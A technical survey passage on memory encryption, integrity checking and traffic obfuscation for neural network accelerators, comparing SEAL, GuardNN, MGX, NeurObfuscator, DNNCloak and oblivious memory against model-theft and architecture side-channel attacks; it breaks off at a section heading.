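NPUFort encrypts only part of the data because full encryption can slow an accelerator badly. Zuo and colleagues examined this problem on a simulated Nvidia GTX 480, a GPU with six memory controllers. Its memory can deliver about 177 gigabytes a second, but six AES engines, one in each controller, can process only 48. Matching the memory would take 23 engines. Zuo and colleagues considered that too much chip area and power, since one engine typically occupies more than a square millimetre and can draw hundreds of milliwatts or more.

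Encrypting everything reduced the number of instructions the simulated GPU completed per clock cycle by 30 to 38 per cent across three image classifiers, and increased the time to classify an image by 39 to 60 per cent. Counter mode did not help, because it hides the wait for each block without letting the engine process more blocks per second. It also increased memory accesses by 31 to 35 per cent, because the GPU had to fetch the version numbers. In a separate matrix multiplication test, counter mode outperformed direct encryption only when the chip had a 1,536-kilobyte cache for version numbers, twice the size of the GPU's main shared cache.

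Other assumptions give a very different result. *A Secure Encryption Scheme for Deep Learning Accelerators*, which used the same simulator, reports that counter mode was more than three times as fast as direct encryption and only about 13 per cent slower than no encryption. Counter mode helps most when waiting for memory is the bottleneck, but in Zuo and colleagues' simulation the bottleneck was the encryption engines' throughput.

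SEAL reduces the amount of data that needs encryption. In each layer, it groups the weights that multiply the same input channel and adds up their absolute values. It ranks the groups by this total and encrypts the top half. The reasoning comes from pruning, the practice of deleting a network's smallest weights. Retraining can usually restore a pruned network's accuracy, which suggests that the small weights are worth little to a thief.

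Encrypting the chosen weights is not enough if the attacker can read the feature maps on both sides of the layer. The output is the input multiplied by the weights, so someone who knows the input and output can solve for the weights. SEAL therefore encrypts the input channel belonging to each encrypted group as well. Suppose that an output value is the sum of two products:

13 = 2 × 5 + 3 × 1

SEAL encrypts the input value 2 and its weight 5, but leaves the input value 3, its weight 1 and the output 13 readable. An attacker can subtract 3 × 1 from 13 to learn that the hidden product is 10, but can't tell which two numbers produced it.

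Zuo and colleagues go too far in concluding from this kind of argument that the hidden values are secure. If a second readable output multiplies the same hidden input by a hidden weight of 4, the attacker can work out that the product is 8. Dividing 10 by 8 then gives the ratio of the two hidden weights, 5 to 4, but not their actual values. A real layer adds up dozens of hidden products at once and then applies further operations, so separating them would be much harder, but the equations still restrict what the hidden weights can be.

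SEAL also stores the version number for each 128-byte line of data in an extra 8 bytes on an additional memory chip, which the controller reads at the same time as the data. This removes the separate memory accesses that counter mode normally needs. The controller checks one spare bit in those 8 bytes to see whether the line is encrypted, so unencrypted lines can bypass the AES engine.

Together, the two changes made the GPU 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as with full encryption and left it 5 to 7 per cent slower than with no encryption. Selective encryption provided most of the gain. These figures come from a simulation of one GPU with one engine per controller. A chip with faster encryption hardware would gain less.

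### How Zuo and colleagues tested the security

Zuo and colleagues chose the share of weights to encrypt by building the copies that an attacker might make. They trained the three classifiers on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The simulated attacker had 5,000 other images, generated 40,000 more from them, and used the target network to label these. The attacker then kept the weights that SEAL had left unencrypted and trained the rest. SEAL fully encrypted the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer to prevent the attacker from working inwards from the known inputs and outputs.

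An attacker who could read every weight made a copy with about 94 per cent accuracy. When all the weights were encrypted, the attacker had to train a copy from scratch, which reached 75 per cent. Encrypting the most important 20 per cent of weights lowered the copy's accuracy to about 80 per cent, and encrypting 40 per cent or more gave almost the same result as full encryption.

Zuo and colleagues also used the copies to design adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. When the attacker had no weights, about 20 per cent of these images also fooled the target. The success rate was the same when SEAL encrypted at least half of the weights, so its designers chose 50 per cent. The rate rose quickly when SEAL encrypted less than 40 per cent.

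In the tests, the readable half of the weights did not help an attacker who trained the other half on labelled images. Zuo and colleagues did not test an attacker who also used the readable feature maps to set up equations for the hidden weights. They also left out tampering, which they considered a matter for separate integrity checks.

Zuo and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already learned the architecture, for example from the memory access pattern, and provided it even in the comparison with full encryption. Their tests therefore did not measure whether SEAL hides the architecture. Someone could build the 75 per cent copy from the architecture, a modest set of images and the target's answers. Shrivastava and Sarangi gave SEAL the same verdict as NPUFort in both of their comparisons, but SEAL's designers had not claimed to hide the access pattern.

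Selective encryption may even make the architecture easier to find. SEAL encrypts whole channels of a feature map, and encrypted data look random while unencrypted data usually do not. If the accelerator stores the map one channel at a time, transitions between encrypted and unencrypted data fall on channel boundaries. In VGG-16, the first partly encrypted map is the input to the third convolutional layer, which has 112 × 112 values in each channel. At one byte per value, neighbouring transitions would always be a multiple of 12,544 bytes apart. An attacker could then work out the map's width from the stored data, without knowing the order or timing of memory accesses.

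## Application-specific memory protection with the architecture treated as public

GuardNN encrypts everything an accelerator keeps in off-chip memory and can also check it for tampering, but it does not hide the network's architecture. In simulations by its designers, Hua and colleagues, encryption and tamper checking together slowed the accelerator by only about 5 per cent. In the version published in 2022, they aim to protect the inputs, training data, weights, predictions and all intermediate results, and state that they treat the network's structure as public. They trust only the accelerator and its manufacturer.

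Their claim that the traffic reveals nothing about the weights or inputs amounts to an equation. Let trace(A, w, x) be the memory trace, including its timings, that an accelerator produces when it runs architecture A with weights w on input x. Any other weights w′ and any other input x′ of the same size should give the same trace:

trace(A, w, x) = trace(A, w′, x′)

The equation does not hold under dynamic pruning, in which the accelerator skips work depending on the values it processes. Since A is the same on both sides, the equation does not protect the architecture.

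In their 2022 paper, Hua and colleagues mention attacks that infer a network's structure from memory accesses and timing, and in the next sentence write that GuardNN is secure against memory and timing side channels. This can mislead, because the claim is true only of the secrets they set out to protect, which do not include the network's structure. They base the claim on the accelerator's fixed schedule and report no experiment comparing traces for different weights or inputs.

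When GuardNN only encrypts, it adds no memory accesses at all, so an observer counts exactly the same blocks as on an unprotected chip.

### What the untrusted host receives

An attacker who controls the host does not need a trace, because the host must have the architecture to plan the schedule. In the session that Hua and colleagues describe in their 2020 preprint, the user sends the host encrypted weights and an unencrypted description of the network.

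The designers decided against putting the planning software inside a trusted execution environment on the CPU, because the CPU and the accelerator would then both need such an environment, with a secure channel between them. The user would need a way to check the combination, possibly across several vendors, and would have to trust much more code. The GuardNN prototype has 21,800 lines: about 9,000 for the original accelerator, 8,300 for the protection and 4,500 for the firmware that runs the new instructions. Hua and colleagues estimate that the equivalent for a CPU has millions of lines. GuardNN needs so little trusted code partly because it does not hide the architecture from the host.

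### The instructions

GuardNN keeps the accelerator's existing instructions, such as Forward, which computes a layer, and adds seven more. The accelerator uses two encryption keys. It shares the session key with the user and protects data in DRAM with the memory key, which it does not share.

| Instruction | What the accelerator does | What leaves the chip |
|---|---|---|
| GetPK | Returns its public key and the manufacturer's certificate | Public information |
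| InitSession | Clears its state, agrees on a session key with the user, picks a new memory key | Public values for the key exchange |
| SetWeight | Decrypts the user's weights and re-encrypts them | Weights under the memory key |
| SetInput | Does the same with an input | Input under the memory key |
| SetReadCTR | Notes which counter value to use when reading a range of addresses | Nothing |
| Forward | Computes a layer | Feature map under the memory key |
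| ExportOutput | Decrypts the result and re-encrypts it for the user | Result under the session key |
| SignOutput | Signs a record of the computation | A digital signature |

A session starts when the host fetches the accelerator's public key and certificate and passes them to the user, who checks that they belong to a genuine chip. The user and the accelerator then use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a secret key. The host relays their messages but cannot work out the key. The user sends the encrypted weights once and can then send any number of inputs. For each input, the host issues SetInput, then SetReadCTR and Forward for every layer, and finally ExportOutput.

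On the prototype, the key exchange took 23.1 milliseconds and importing VGG's weights took 43.3, both once per session. Importing an image took 0.1 milliseconds, exporting the result took 0.01, and signing each output took 4.8. Hua and colleagues call this overhead negligible, which is reasonable for VGG, because the prototype needed about 111 milliseconds per image with 512 multiplier blocks. But AlexNet took only about 6 milliseconds per image on the same hardware, and about 4 with 1,024 blocks. The 2020 preprint suggests signing one output while the accelerator works on the next input, but at 4 milliseconds per image, signing every output would still delay the accelerator because each signature takes longer than processing an image.

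### Why no sequence of instructions releases a secret

The host can issue these instructions in any order and with any arguments. It could skip layers, run them twice or point the accelerator at the wrong addresses. But no instruction in the table sends weights, inputs or feature maps out unencrypted, so misusing the instructions only produces incorrect results, which the host cannot read either.

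An untrusted host cannot recover a previous user's data by starting a new session with its own key. InitSession clears the keys and data on the chip and generates a new memory key, so the accelerator can no longer decrypt what the previous user left in DRAM. The host also cannot learn anything about secret values by timing unusual instruction sequences, provided that each instruction's timing does not depend on those values. GuardNN requires the accelerator to meet this condition, so its security against an untrusted host depends partly on its side-channel claim.

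This lets GuardNN protect secrets without checking for tampering. A CPU enclave cannot do the same, because the program inside it is allowed to output unencrypted data, and an attacker who altered that program could make it release a secret. A GuardNN user chooses at the start of a session whether to accept the overhead of integrity checks as well.

Without integrity checks, the user can't rely on the network's output. In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted value, so an attacker with access to the memory could change a weight or a feature map undetected. The scheme assumes that the same user owns the model and the input, since a single session key protects both.

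### Counters instead of stored version numbers

A CPU has to store its version numbers in DRAM because programs write to memory in unpredictable patterns. A neural network accelerator normally writes every part of a layer's output feature map the same number of times, so one version number can cover the whole map. Different blocks still get different masks because each mask also depends on the block's address.

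In the 2022 design, GuardNN builds a 64-bit version number for feature maps from two counters on the chip. One counts the inputs the user has sent. The other counts the layers that have written their output for the current input, and returns to zero when a new input arrives. Suppose that a three-layer network is processing its second input, and that each layer writes its output once:

| Step | Read counter set by the host | Version number for writing |
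|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | The number used for the imported input | (2, 0) |
| Layer 2 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| Layer 3 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| ExportOutput | 2 | None |

The accelerator sets the write counter, and the host cannot roll it back. For reads, the host supplies the counter value through SetReadCTR, using its schedule to determine which layer wrote each feature map. If layer 3 also added in the output of layer 1 through a bypass, the host would set the value to 0 for the addresses holding layer 1's output and to 1 for those holding layer 2's. The accelerator therefore does not have to track the network's connections.

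If the host supplies a wrong value, the accelerator decrypts with the wrong mask. Suppose that it reads layer 2's output with the number (2, 0) instead of (2, 1):

decrypted value = data ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ 2, 1) ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ 2, 0)

The two masks do not cancel, so the next layer computes on effectively random numbers. The host has made the user's answer useless, but it learns nothing because the accelerator encrypts the result under a new version number before writing it out.

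Weights have their own counter, which stays constant during inference and increases when the user loads new weights. According to the 2020 preprint, if any counter reaches its limit, the accelerator stops and the user must start a new session. InitSession resets the counters to zero, but the new memory key prevents the old masks from repeating.

The preprint numbers the layers differently. It gives the imported input (2, 0), so the three layers write with (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3). The 2022 paper does not specify the imported input's number. If the input and the first layer's output both used (2, 0), the host could make them share a mask by ordering the layer to write its output over the input. The preprint prevents this by giving the two different numbers.

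### Replay without a hash tree

When integrity protection is on, every block also has a message authentication code (MAC). GuardNN has no hash tree because it stores no version numbers in DRAM for an attacker to replace. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) lists GuardNN among the designs that still rely on integrity trees, but neither version of GuardNN uses one.

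Because the host controls the read counters, an attacker can still replay old data. Suppose layers 1 and 3 write to the same addresses. The attacker saves a block and its MAC after layer 1, restores both after layer 3, and has the host set the read counter to 0 instead of 2. The data, address and version number all match the old MAC, so the block passes the MAC check.

GuardNN detects the false read counter at the end. The accelerator keeps a running hash, a short fingerprint, of every instruction and its arguments, including the counter values the host supplied. SignOutput signs this hash together with the hashes of the weights, input and output. The false counter changes the instruction hash, but to see that the hash is wrong, the user must know the correct sequence of instructions, even though the host planned the schedule. The check also comes later than in Intel's SGX, where a failed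 comparison locks the memory at once.

### One MAC for 512 bytes

The MACs still have to be in DRAM, because they depend on the data and the chip cannot work them out from counters. GuardNN reduces their cost by making each one cover more data. For an 8-byte MAC, the added storage and traffic are:

64-byte block: 8 / 64 = 12.5 per cent

512-byte block: 8 / 512 ≈ 1.6 per cent

The example layer from the start of this report writes 401,408 output values. If each value takes one byte, the accelerator would need 50,176 bytes of MACs with the smaller blocks and 6,272 bytes with the larger ones.

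Hua and colleagues chose 512-byte blocks because CHaiDNN, the open-source accelerator they modified, writes data in pieces of that size. However, the next layer may read the data in different pieces, and the chip must fetch a whole block to check any part of it. *Seculator* objects that 512-byte blocks force the next layer to read data in the order the previous layer wrote it, which is impractical for modern convolutional networks.

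The example layer's input shows how much extra data this can require. Its channels are 56 values wide. If the accelerator stores the channels one after another, row by row, a 10 × 10 patch of one channel stretches over 514 bytes of memory. Checking the patch means reading nine or ten 64-byte blocks (at most 640 bytes) or at least two 512-byte blocks (at least 1,024 bytes). For this patch, the extra data outweighs the saving on MACs, unless the accelerator can keep the rest of the blocks on the chip for the next patch. The larger block is therefore a good choice only when the accelerator's layers move data in pieces that match it. Later designs such as Securator and *SeDA* (2025) use one MAC for a whole layer or more.

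### MGX and layers that write more than once

MGX, by the same four researchers, applies on-chip version numbers and larger MAC blocks to accelerators in general. The version published in 2022 requires trusting more of the system than GuardNN does. A small control processor inside the accelerator runs the program for the whole network and supplies every version number, for both reads and writes. The user sends this program through an encrypted channel to a trusted execution environment on the host's CPU, which passes it to the accelerator.

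The host's operating system therefore does not receive the architecture directly, whereas it does with GuardNN. But the accelerator's addresses are as visible as before, and the MGX paper excludes address, timing and power side channels from its threat model. The 2020 preprint by Hua and colleagues, which spelled the name MgX, treated the network's architecture as public.

MGX also handles layers that write partial sums to memory. Hua and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying two matrices, A and B, that are too large for the chip. They cut A into two tiles and B into four, so that the result C has two tiles:

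C₁ = A₁B₁ + A₂B₃

C₂ = A₁B₂ + A₂B₄

Suppose that A and B are in memory with version number n. The accelerator works in four steps:

| Step | Computation | Reads partial sum with | Writes result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁B₁ | None | C₁, n + 1 |
| 2 | A₁B₂ | None | C₂, n + 1 |
| 3 | C₁ + A₂B₃ | C₁, n + 1 | C₁, n + 2 |
| 4 | C₂ + A₂B₄ | C₂, n + 1 | C₂, n + 2 |

C₁ and C₂ can share version numbers because they have different addresses. Each address gets a new number every time the accelerator writes to it, and the program always has the latest number because it controls the schedule.

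The same method works across layers. If the maps entering a group of layers have version number n, and layer k writes its output tₖ times, the final output of layer i has the number

n + t₁ + t₂ + … + tᵢ

If the version number starts at n = 10 and three layers write their feature maps once, three times and twice, the finished maps have version numbers 11, 14 and 16. The control processor can keep one 8-byte number for each layer's feature map and one for all the weights, or 1 kilobyte for a network of 127 layers. A two-bit tag in each version number separates feature maps, weights and gradients (the corrections that the accelerator calculates during training), so different kinds of data never share a number at the same address. Hua and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-layer network processing 1,000 inputs a second could run for about 280,000 years before the version numbers ran out.

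### The GuardNN prototype

For the 2022 paper, Hua and colleagues built GuardNN on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits designers can reconfigure after manufacture. They ran four image classifiers (AlexNet, GoogleNet, ResNet and VGG) in eight configurations with 128 to 1,024 multiplier blocks and 6-bit or 8-bit numbers. The slowdown ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 per cent.

The slowdown came mainly from the three AES engines, which could not always keep up with the memory. ResNet with 8-bit numbers slowed by 1.2 per cent with 128 multiplier blocks and by 2.4 per cent with 1,024, because a faster accelerator needs its data sooner. Adding a fourth engine reduced the largest slowdown from 3.1 to 1.9 per cent. The 2020 preprint had tested only one configuration, with 512 blocks and 8-bit numbers, and reported slowdowns of 0.27 to 1.83 per cent.

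The prototype encrypts data but does not check its integrity. It also cannot prove to a remote user that it is genuine, because the FPGA did not support secure attestation of its configuration. Hua and colleagues describe it mainly as a demonstration that the design works. All their figures for integrity checking and for large accelerators come from simulation.

### Simulated speed against general-purpose protection

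The simulations in both 2022 papers model a large accelerator based on Google's TPU-v1, and the MGX simulations also model a small one like those in phones. The simulations compare each paper's scheme with the general-purpose memory encryption engine that Gueron described for SGX.

In the GuardNN simulations of nine networks, which included language and speech models, the general-purpose engine increased memory traffic by 35.3 per cent on average for inference and 37.8 per cent for training. GuardNN with integrity checking increased it by 2.4 and 2.3 per cent. The MGX simulations gave similar results for inference, with about 36 per cent more traffic for the general-purpose engine and 2.4 per cent for MGX. The average slowdowns were:

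| 2022 paper | Protection | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNN | General-purpose engine | 25% | 29% |
| GuardNN | Encryption and integrity | 5% | 7% |
| GuardNN | Encryption only | 4% | 5% |
| MGX | General-purpose engine | 24% | 32% |
| MGX | Larger MAC blocks only | 16% | 20% |
| MGX | On-chip version numbers only | 8% | 12% |
| MGX | Both | 3.2% | 4.7% |

The GuardNN paper gives its averages as 1.05, 1.07, 1.04 and 1.05 per cent, apparently by mistake. Its comparison table lists 1.05 for VGG as a multiple of the unprotected running time, and the accompanying text describes this as a 5 per cent overhead. The table above therefore treats the averages as multiples too.

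MGX's on-chip version numbers reduce overhead more than its larger blocks do, because they remove both the stored version numbers and the tree that protects them, while larger blocks reduce only the overhead of the MACs. Neither change alone comes close to the reduction from both together. Larger blocks help less with networks that read memory irregularly. For example, DLRM, a recommendation model, looks up short entries scattered through very large tables, so Hua and colleagues kept a MAC for every 64 bytes of those tables.

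MGX's training figures are less reliable than its inference figures. The simulator could not model the weight-update step, so the results omit the writes that replace every weight in each round of training.

The 2020 preprints reported lower overheads, but for a different and much smaller accelerator, CHaiDNN, and four image classifiers. The MgX preprint reported a slowdown of under 1 per cent with MgX, whereas the general-purpose engine slowed inference by 15 per cent and training by 24 per cent. The GuardNN preprint reported under 2 per cent for GuardNN, against 29 and 30 per cent for the general-purpose engine. The two preprints report identical average increases in memory traffic, including 0.8 per cent for inference with their own schemes, so they should not count as separate confirmations. However, the MgX preprint describes one MAC per kilobyte, which would add 0.8 per cent, while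 the GuardNN preprint describes one per 512 bytes, which should add twice that.

Much of the difference between the preprints' slowdowns comes from the number of memory channels they simulated. The GuardNN preprint assumed one channel for most of its tests, and the MgX preprint assumed two. With general-purpose protection, AlexNet ran 44 per cent slower on one channel, 20 per cent slower on two and 4 per cent slower on four. The extra traffic causes little slowdown when the accelerator has bandwidth to spare, so the application-specific scheme is most useful on cheaper hardware with slow memory.

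Hua and colleagues also compare GuardNN with running the network in a trusted execution environment on a CPU. For VGG-16, the simulated accelerator performed 3,222 billion operations a second and the CPU 0.81 billion. Most of this gap comes from the difference in hardware, because the accelerator had about 65,000 multipliers and the CPU test used a single core. The overhead of protection was 5 per cent on the accelerator and 61 per cent on the CPU.

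### Graphs, genomes and video

An accelerator that uses on-chip version numbers can read memory in whatever order the application needs. In the MgX preprint, Hua and colleagues reduce the requirements to two: each write to an address must use a new number, and each read must use the number from the latest write to that address.

This makes the method suitable for graph processing. PageRank, for example, scores the nodes of a network, such as web pages, by the links between them, repeating the calculation over many rounds. Each round writes every score once, so the round number can serve as the version number. The accelerator reads the old scores with the previous round's number. The links never change, so their version number stays constant. The links are split into tiles of different sizes, but the tiles are the same in every round, so one MAC can cover each tile.

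Hua and colleagues simulated PageRank and breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, on six graphs. On average, general-purpose protection slowed them by 32.7 per cent and MGX slowed them by 5.0 per cent.

They also studied Darwin, an accelerator that matches DNA fragments to a reference genome. Two counters, one for the genome and one for the current batch of fragments, provide all its version numbers. Its reads are scattered and vary in size, so they kept a MAC for every 64 bytes. Memory traffic rose by 12.5 per cent, all of it from those MACs, compared with 34 per cent under general-purpose protection. In a simulation of only part of the workload, the slowdown was 4 per cent instead of 14.

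For an H.264 video decoder, the version number combines the video number and the frame number. The decoder processes frames out of order because some depend on later ones, but it writes each address only once per frame. Hua and colleagues checked that decoding still worked correctly but did not report its speed.

On-chip version numbers do not by themselves make memory traffic independent of secrets. Darwin, for example, reads the parts of the reference genome where a DNA fragment might match, so the addresses it reads depend on the fragment. MGX encrypts the fragment and the genome, but someone watching the memory bus could still learn roughly where in the genome the fragment belongs.

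## Disguising the traffic with shuffling, dummy accesses and fixed rates

Even when an accelerator keeps a network's weights and inputs secret, its traffic can reveal how many layers the network has and how large they are. Traffic obfuscation tries to hide this architecture by changing the traffic itself. The methods with the least overhead rewrite the network's software and may slow it by only a few per cent. The strongest methods make the traffic identical for every network, which can require moving many times as much data.

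### Decoy layers that leave the answers unchanged

A developer can rearrange a network's calculations in many ways without changing its output. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) disguises a network's architecture this way, entirely in software, so it works on existing GPUs. The tool combines eight kinds of change, such as splitting a layer in two or inserting a layer that passes its input on unchanged.

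Take the example layer from the start of this report, with 128 filters and 73,728 weights. Splitting the filters into two groups gives two layers with 36,864 weights each. Both read the same input, and each writes half of the output. The tool can also make a layer look wider by duplicating some of its output channels. If the next layer multiplied a channel's value a by a weight w, it can now multiply each of the two copies by half as much:

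w × a = (w / 2) × a + (w / 2) × a

Splitting a layer in two slowed it by 21 to 27 per cent, and adding a layer that passes its input on slowed it by 39 to 89 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore changed only some of the layers. They chose them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best solutions so far, to find the most confusing disguise within a set time budget.

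The test attacker used sequence models like DeepSniffer's, trained on thousands of random networks and supplied with exact measurements from Nvidia's profiling tool. With a disguise that slowed ResNet-18 by 2 per cent, the attacker's predicted layer sequence needed 44 corrections, or 2.44 per real layer. In a separate test, with a disguise that slowed one layer of VGG-19 by 2 per cent, the attacker estimated that the layer had 207 input and 93 output channels, when the true numbers were 64 and 128.

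Both results make the defence look stronger than it is. The genetic algorithm searched for disguises that caused errors in particular prediction models, and Li and colleagues then used the same models to measure its success. Those models had also not been trained on disguised networks. The most effective way to make them mispredict a layer's dimensions was to change how the software cuts the layer into tiles. This alters how often the hardware rereads the same data, but not how many different addresses it uses. The change would therefore not affect an attacker on an accelerator's memory bus who counts each address once, as in the VGG-16 example.

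Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) designed *DNN-Alias* to make a network's layers resemble each other, rather than tuning the disguise to one attacker. They reasoned that these attacks work because each type of layer has a recognisable combination of running time, memory reads and memory writes. The tool uses similar changes, such as splitting and inserting layers, and its genetic algorithm searches for those that reduce the standard deviation of each quantity across the GPU programs that carry out the layers.

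They tested the tool on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, allowing it to slow the network by 20 or 60 per cent. The attacker's average error on well-known image classifiers rose from 0.05 to 1.8 corrections per layer. The error was about 2.5 times as high as with NeurObfuscator under the same time budgets. The architecture that the attacker extracted for VGG-11 was too inaccurate to train successfully.

The layers were still far from identical. In ResNet-20, the standard deviation of their running times fell by only 32 per cent. The disguised networks also differed from the originals by an average of only 0.1 corrections per layer, so most of the attacker's error came from misreading the trace. An attacker who learned to read disguised traces correctly would recover nearly the original architecture.

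Ahmadi and colleagues tested NeuroUnlock, an attack that learns to reverse such disguises. It reduced the error to about 0.9 for DNN-Alias and 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. Even with an error of about 0.9, the recovered copy of VGG-11 trained to an accuracy only about 10 per cent below the original's, so the number of wrong layers is a poor measure of how much a thief has gained.

Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022) made this objection central to *ObfuNAS*. They assumed that the attacker reads the disguised architecture perfectly and trains it as well as the owner could. In one of their examples, the original network classified 77.2 per cent of small images correctly, while a decoy that looked very different reached 93.02 per cent once trained, so the attacker would have obtained a better design than the owner's.

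The original network in that example was weak and therefore easy to improve on, but Zhou and colleagues found smaller gains with strong networks too. They applied NeurObfuscator's changes, except those to compilation and scheduling, to eight efficient networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. All eight decoys were more accurate than their originals, by 0.18 to 0.63 percentage points. Most of the changes make a network larger, and larger networks are often more accurate when trained from scratch.

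ObfuNAS searches for decoy architectures that train badly. It can, for example, add a connection between two layers and multiply its signal by zero. The connection has no effect in the owner's network, but a thief who copies the architecture does not know about the zero and trains with the connection active. On one small network, this lowered the thief's accuracy from 84.61 to 82.65 per cent and added no counted arithmetic operations. The largest drop was from 89.63 to 87.02 per cent, for 14 per cent more computation. On the eight ImageNet networks, the decoys' accuracy ranged from 0.37 points below the originals' to 0.16 points above.

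A two-point loss would not deter a thief who only needs a good model, though it may matter to a company selling the most accurate one on the market.

### Hiding where a layer ends and how large it is

The attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh finds the end of a layer by watching for the first read from a freshly written address. Liu and colleagues obscure that moment by having the accelerator move the data it is about to use to new, randomly chosen locations shortly before each layer boundary, so an observer can no longer match reads with earlier writes.

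Moving the data must not reveal where each piece goes. In the simplest version, the accelerator reads a range of addresses in order into private on-chip memory, re-encrypts the data, and writes it back in a secret new arrangement, filling the addresses in order. An observer sees the same sequence of reads and writes whatever the arrangement, which makes this an oblivious shuffle. Liu and colleagues used the Melbourne shuffle, a version that needs less private memory, proportional to √N for N values.

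The accelerator shuffles only a limited number of addresses at each layer boundary, between 64 and 512 in the experiments. The shuffled data covers the same number of clock cycles, and the true boundary lies somewhere in that window. With 512 addresses, an attacker has to consider about 512 positions for the start of a layer and 512 for its end, or 262,144 combinations.

Two further measures increase an observer's uncertainty. At compile time, the software scatters the network's data across memory so that neighbouring values no longer have neighbouring addresses. This adds no memory accesses. The accelerator also makes dummy accesses inside each window until it has read and written every shuffled address once. More dummy accesses would not help, because an observer can recognise and ignore repeated accesses to the same address.

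Liu and colleagues tested the defence on the same four small networks as their simulated attack. With all three measures, the number of candidate architectures grew exponentially with the number of shuffled addresses. They show the results only in charts, and the scale for the largest network runs to 10²⁰. The average increase in memory accesses was:

| Addresses shuffled at each boundary | Extra memory accesses |
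|---|---|
| 64 | 4.48% |
| 128 | 11.23% |
| 256 | 16.56% |
| 512 | 39.34% |

With 512 addresses, the increase ranged from about 17 per cent on the two deepest networks to 88 per cent on one of the others. Liu and colleagues present the smaller increase on deeper networks as an advantage, because a window of fixed size adds proportionally less overhead when layers are larger, but it also hides proportionally less. VGG-16's first layer writes 3,211,264 values, so a window of 512 addresses blurs that count by at most 0.016 per cent. It blurs the count of the layer's weights much more, because there are only 1,728 of them.

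The candidate counts are also based on an attacker who overlooks useful evidence. With all the measures in place, the simulated attacker knows only that the real reads and writes cannot exceed the total observed. But dummy accesses occur only inside the windows, which Liu and colleagues assume the attacker can recognise. Every write outside a window is real, so counting these writes gives a lower limit as well. In a large layer, the two limits would be close together.

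Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, argue that shuffling cannot hide the reads that follow writes. This is true for large layers, because most of a feature map lies outside the shuffling window and the next layer reads it from the addresses where the previous layer wrote it. DNNCloak therefore adds false layer boundaries instead of hiding the real ones. It splits each layer into a random number of sublayers, each of which reads the output of the one before, as a real layer would.

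The accelerator also keeps a random part of each feature map in a 16- or 32-kilobyte on-chip buffer, so the amount it writes to memory no longer equals the map's size. VGG-16's feature maps are about 1 to 6 megabytes each. Splitting each map into 32 pieces makes the pieces 32 to 192 kilobytes, so a 32-kilobyte buffer can hold all of the smallest piece but only a sixth of the largest. A small circuit scrambles the addresses. Dummy accesses raise the traffic of pooling layers, which otherwise access memory about a third as often as convolutional layers.

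Che and Wang calculated how many architectures an attacker would have to consider for AlexNet. They also retrained the network with the sublayers in place, using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes:

| Average sublayers per layer | Possible architectures | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
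| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

The last accuracy is no better than guessing. It applies to an attacker who takes every sublayer for a real layer and tries to train the result. A more careful attacker would try to put the sublayers back together, and the large numbers in the table correspond to the ways of doing so. AlexNet has eight layers, so 32 sublayers each make 256 in total, with 255 gaps between them. Seven of the gaps are real boundaries, and the number of ways to choose seven gaps out of 255 is:

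255! / (7! × 248!) ≈ 1.28 × 10¹³

The 24 architectures in the first row are a different kind of count because they are the combinations of layer dimensions that Hua, Zhang and Suh found for AlexNet.

The calculation assumes that every gap is equally likely to be a real layer boundary, but the design may reveal which ones are. To reduce memory traffic, the accelerator keeps a layer's filters on the chip while it works through the sublayers. If the filters fit, it fetches new weights only when a real layer begins. Scrambling the addresses does not hide this, because an attacker can still recognize weights as data that the accelerator reads but never writes. Che and Wang did not test an attacker who uses this clue.

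In simulations of four networks, the disguise increased the time spent on memory by 26 per cent on average. Che and Wang emphasise that DNNCloak needs 14 per cent less memory time than an unprotected network, but that reduction comes from a separate part of the design, which prunes the smallest 40 per cent of the weights. An unprotected network could be pruned too, so 26 per cent is the better estimate of the overhead of the disguise.

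### Oblivious memory

All of these schemes leave part of the original pattern in place, and their security depends on which attacks the attacker thinks of trying. Oblivious RAM (ORAM), by contrast, mathematically guarantees that the sequence of addresses on the bus gives no information about which data a program uses.

The crudest way to achieve this is to read and rewrite the entire memory at every access, but practical schemes move less data. In Path ORAM, a common design, the memory is a tree of small containers, and the chip assigns each block of data to a random path from the root to a leaf. To use a block, the chip reads all the containers along its path, assigns the block to a new random path, then re-encrypts the containers and writes them back. The next time the program needs that block, the chip follows an unrelated path. Reads and writes look alike because each access does both.

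Oblivious memory requires many extra accesses for every useful one. Liu and colleagues note that the average number grows at least in proportion to log N, where N is the number of addresses. For about a million addresses, log₂ N is 20, but the actual number of accesses also depends on a constant factor. An oblivious shuffle has less overhead for data that the accelerator uses only once, because its total overhead grows in proportion to N instead of N × log N. Estimates of the extra memory bandwidth for oblivious memory run as high as ten times, and Ahmadi and colleagues cite a similar figure for the delay. This is a particular problem for accelerators because memory bandwidth often already limits their speed.

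Oblivious memory would defeat the address counting in the VGG-16 example. The attacker could no longer sort the first layer's 52,555 blocks into input, weights and output, or see which later layer reads the output. But it does not hide the number of accesses or how long they last. If the accelerator pauses between layers, the attacker can still count the first layer's requests and divide by the scheme's known overhead to recover the total of 52,555. As the attack that used only bandwidth showed, the rise and fall of traffic can be enough to find many layer boundaries.

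*InvisiMem* (2017) avoids most of this overhead by using memory chips that contain their own logic. The processor encrypts the addresses before sending them, and the memory decrypts them. The two exchange packets at a constant rate, which hides the timing. The design's overheads in performance, space, energy and bandwidth are one to two orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier solutions, but it does not work with standard DRAM modules.

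### Shaping requests to a fixed pattern

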